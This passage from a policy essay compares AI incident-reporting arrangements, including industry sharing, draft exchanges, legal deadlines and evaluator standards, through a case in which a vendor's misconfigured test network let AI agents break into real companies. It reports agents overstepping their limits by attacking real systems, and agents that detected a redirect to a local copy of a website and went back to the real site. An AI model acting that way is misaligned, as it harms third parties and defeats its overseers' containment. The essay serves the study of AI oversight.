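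For incidents found in its review of old records, OpenAI lets the affected organisation choose whether to be named and otherwise publishes a general account. In *What Also Happened*, thezvi calls this slow-walking and complains that the announcements came on Friday afternoons. Letting the organisation choose is reasonable, since a rival seldom needs to know who the victim was. But a general account may also leave out what kind of test was running and which assumption failed, which a rival does need to know.

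Krell raises a deeper objection to copying software security. When a model uses access it should not have had, there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish", and the model may not do the same thing again. This describes recklessness in a model well, but it doesn't fit Irregular's open connection or the flaw in Artifactory, which engineers could find and fix. Developers could use a numbered catalogue for faults in test environments. For a model's tendencies, it would be better to circulate a test that other companies can run on their own models, as SAFE proposes.

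### Rules for outside evaluators

Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for evaluators after Trajectory Labs' agents probed its website. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, summarises them as informed consent before testing, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Epoch AI had not agreed to take part in Trajectory's test, so informed consent presumably means consent from any organisation whose systems the agents might use.

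The case shows why monitoring has to be active. Trajectory twice redirected the agents to a local copy of the website, but each time they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and returned to it. Trajectory also reported a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

The standards have no legal force. Neely concedes that two voluntary reports are a weak basis for a new norm and that self-reporting has failed in the past, but he argues that each organisation knew the other would publish, which disciplined both. He compares this to the insurers who classified ships and tested electrical equipment before governments regulated either.

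That discipline depends on the victim noticing something. Epoch AI detected the agents and built a trap for them, but the organisations attacked in Irregular's tests did not detect the agents. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Irregular waited until 14 August to publish its post-mortem and did not give the total number of attacks on real systems. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called the post-mortem heavy on "marketing spin".

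Customers could exert some of the missing pressure. A developer can write the three standards into its contracts with vendors and refuse to pay for an evaluation without a complete report. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, OpenAI has said it wants to work with other companies and outside evaluators on better standards for test environments. Robinson advises organisations that buy AI models to ask who evaluated the models and what network boundaries applied during the tests. But a developer that fears publicity may also pay a vendor to keep quiet about an incident, so the contract needs to state that the vendor can warn other customers about a shared fault.

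### Evaluators inside several companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI has pledged to do this too. METR's team at Anthropic already works this way, with far more freedom than Wijk and colleagues had during their visits to OpenAI.

An embedded evaluator can learn of an incident without waiting for the company to decide that it is worth reporting. Having to show records to an outsider can also improve the company's own search for incidents, as it did when Anthropic prepared its transcripts for METR.

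To help other developers, the same evaluator would have to work at several companies and be free to pass on a warning. This could put trade secrets at risk, because an evaluator with access to two laboratories could carry ideas between them, perhaps without meaning to, and would be an attractive target for attackers. METR has disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026, including one in March in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but a breach could do more harm once evaluators have access to several companies' internal systems.

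Barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once would protect secrets but close this channel. A less drastic rule would keep the teams separate but let them exchange a short warning in an agreed form, such as "check whether this vendor's offline machines can reach the internet". Such a warning would not reveal how either company trains its models. The companies would still need to consent in advance, because an evaluator who asks permission after an incident may not get it.

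### One faulty test under each arrangement

The table compares the main features of these designs. "None set" means that the arrangement has no announced deadline.

| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Protection | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members to other members | None set | Confidentiality and limits on use | The company itself |
| SAFE (draft) | Participants to a shared exchange | "Timely" notice to those affected | Confidentiality | Participants jointly |
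| GovAI | Developers to an authority, which shares lessons | Depends on the law | Safe harbour, as a pilot | Independent investigators in serious cases |
| Singapore's pilot | Participating countries and other parties to one another | None set | Secure exchange, still to be designed | Undecided |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI to the public | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | Discretion over legal and security details | OpenAI |
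| Epoch AI's standards | The evaluator, after the test | None set | Undecided | The evaluator |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator to the company and the public | None set | Limited redactions | The evaluator |

The misconfiguration in Irregular's tests shows that these differences have some practical importance. Anthropic found its break-ins on 24 July and disclosed them publicly on 30 July, and Irregular warned its other customers in late July.

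Anthropic could have warned Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft through the Forum on 24 July. This would have given Google and Meta at most a week's extra notice, and they could have ignored it. Microsoft and Amazon would have gained about as much, since they could read Anthropic's post on 30 July. SAFE could have been just as fast if it had existed and Anthropic had joined. An evaluator working inside all these companies could also have passed on the warning on 24 July if its contracts allowed it.

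How quickly developers reported incidents under GovAI's proposal would have depended on the deadline lawmakers set. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, Anthropic would have had to report by 27 July. Google and Meta would have had to report their own break-ins by 3 August, assuming that Irregular told them by 31 July and gave them enough information to recognise an incident. The authority would then have known within about ten days that one vendor's tests had affected four developers. Under California's 15-day deadline, Anthropic's report could have arrived as late as 8 August, after both Anthropic and OpenAI had posted publicly.

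If all four developers had adopted OpenAI's framework, the break-ins would probably have gone on the track without a deadline. Even the 12-day track would have made a difference for Google. If Google received its notice on 31 July, the 12 business days would have ended on 18 August, a month before it confirmed the break-ins. Anthropic and OpenAI published sooner than the six-day track would have required.

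The date for Singapore's pilot is the hardest to estimate. A participating government would first have had to learn of a break-in from a developer, a victim or the press, and the pilot has no deadline for passing on the news.

Epoch AI's standards are the only ones that might have prevented most of the damage. Irregular delivers its results quickly, so if it had monitored its network connections and reported fully after each test, Anthropic could have learned about the January break-in within days. Irregular could then have disconnected the machines, and the break-ins that Anthropic and Google date to April and May might not have happened. This assumes that the monitoring would have detected the problem, but noticing outside traffic from machines that should be offline is easier than judging whether an agent's attack has gone too far.

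Faster sharing after 24 July would have given Irregular's customers little new information, because Irregular warned them anyway. Developers using other vendors had more to gain, particularly from knowing by early August that four companies had run into the same fault.

### Whether recipients must respond

None of these arrangements would clearly have obliged Google or Meta to search their records because of Anthropic's discovery. GovAI would require a developer to plan repairs after its own failure and wants the lessons shared across the industry, but it would not clearly require other developers to act on them.

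*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), an earlier version of the paper that introduced the "national security case", goes further and would let a government agency require improvements from all relevant providers after an incident at one of them. It draws on nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where regulators have comparable powers. The regime covers AI systems only after deployment, so as written it probably would not have covered a break-in during a vendor's test.

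An agency that orders improvements may choose the wrong ones, especially in the first days after an incident, when it knows little about the cause. A duty to answer avoids this, because each company decides how to check and has to explain its decision. Most of the arrangements above could include such a duty. The Forum's members could agree to reply to any warning within two weeks, saying whether they had checked and what they had searched. If Anthropic had sent a warning on 27 July, Google's answer would have been due on 10 August. Anthropic's first search took two days, so two weeks would have allowed time for a narrow search.
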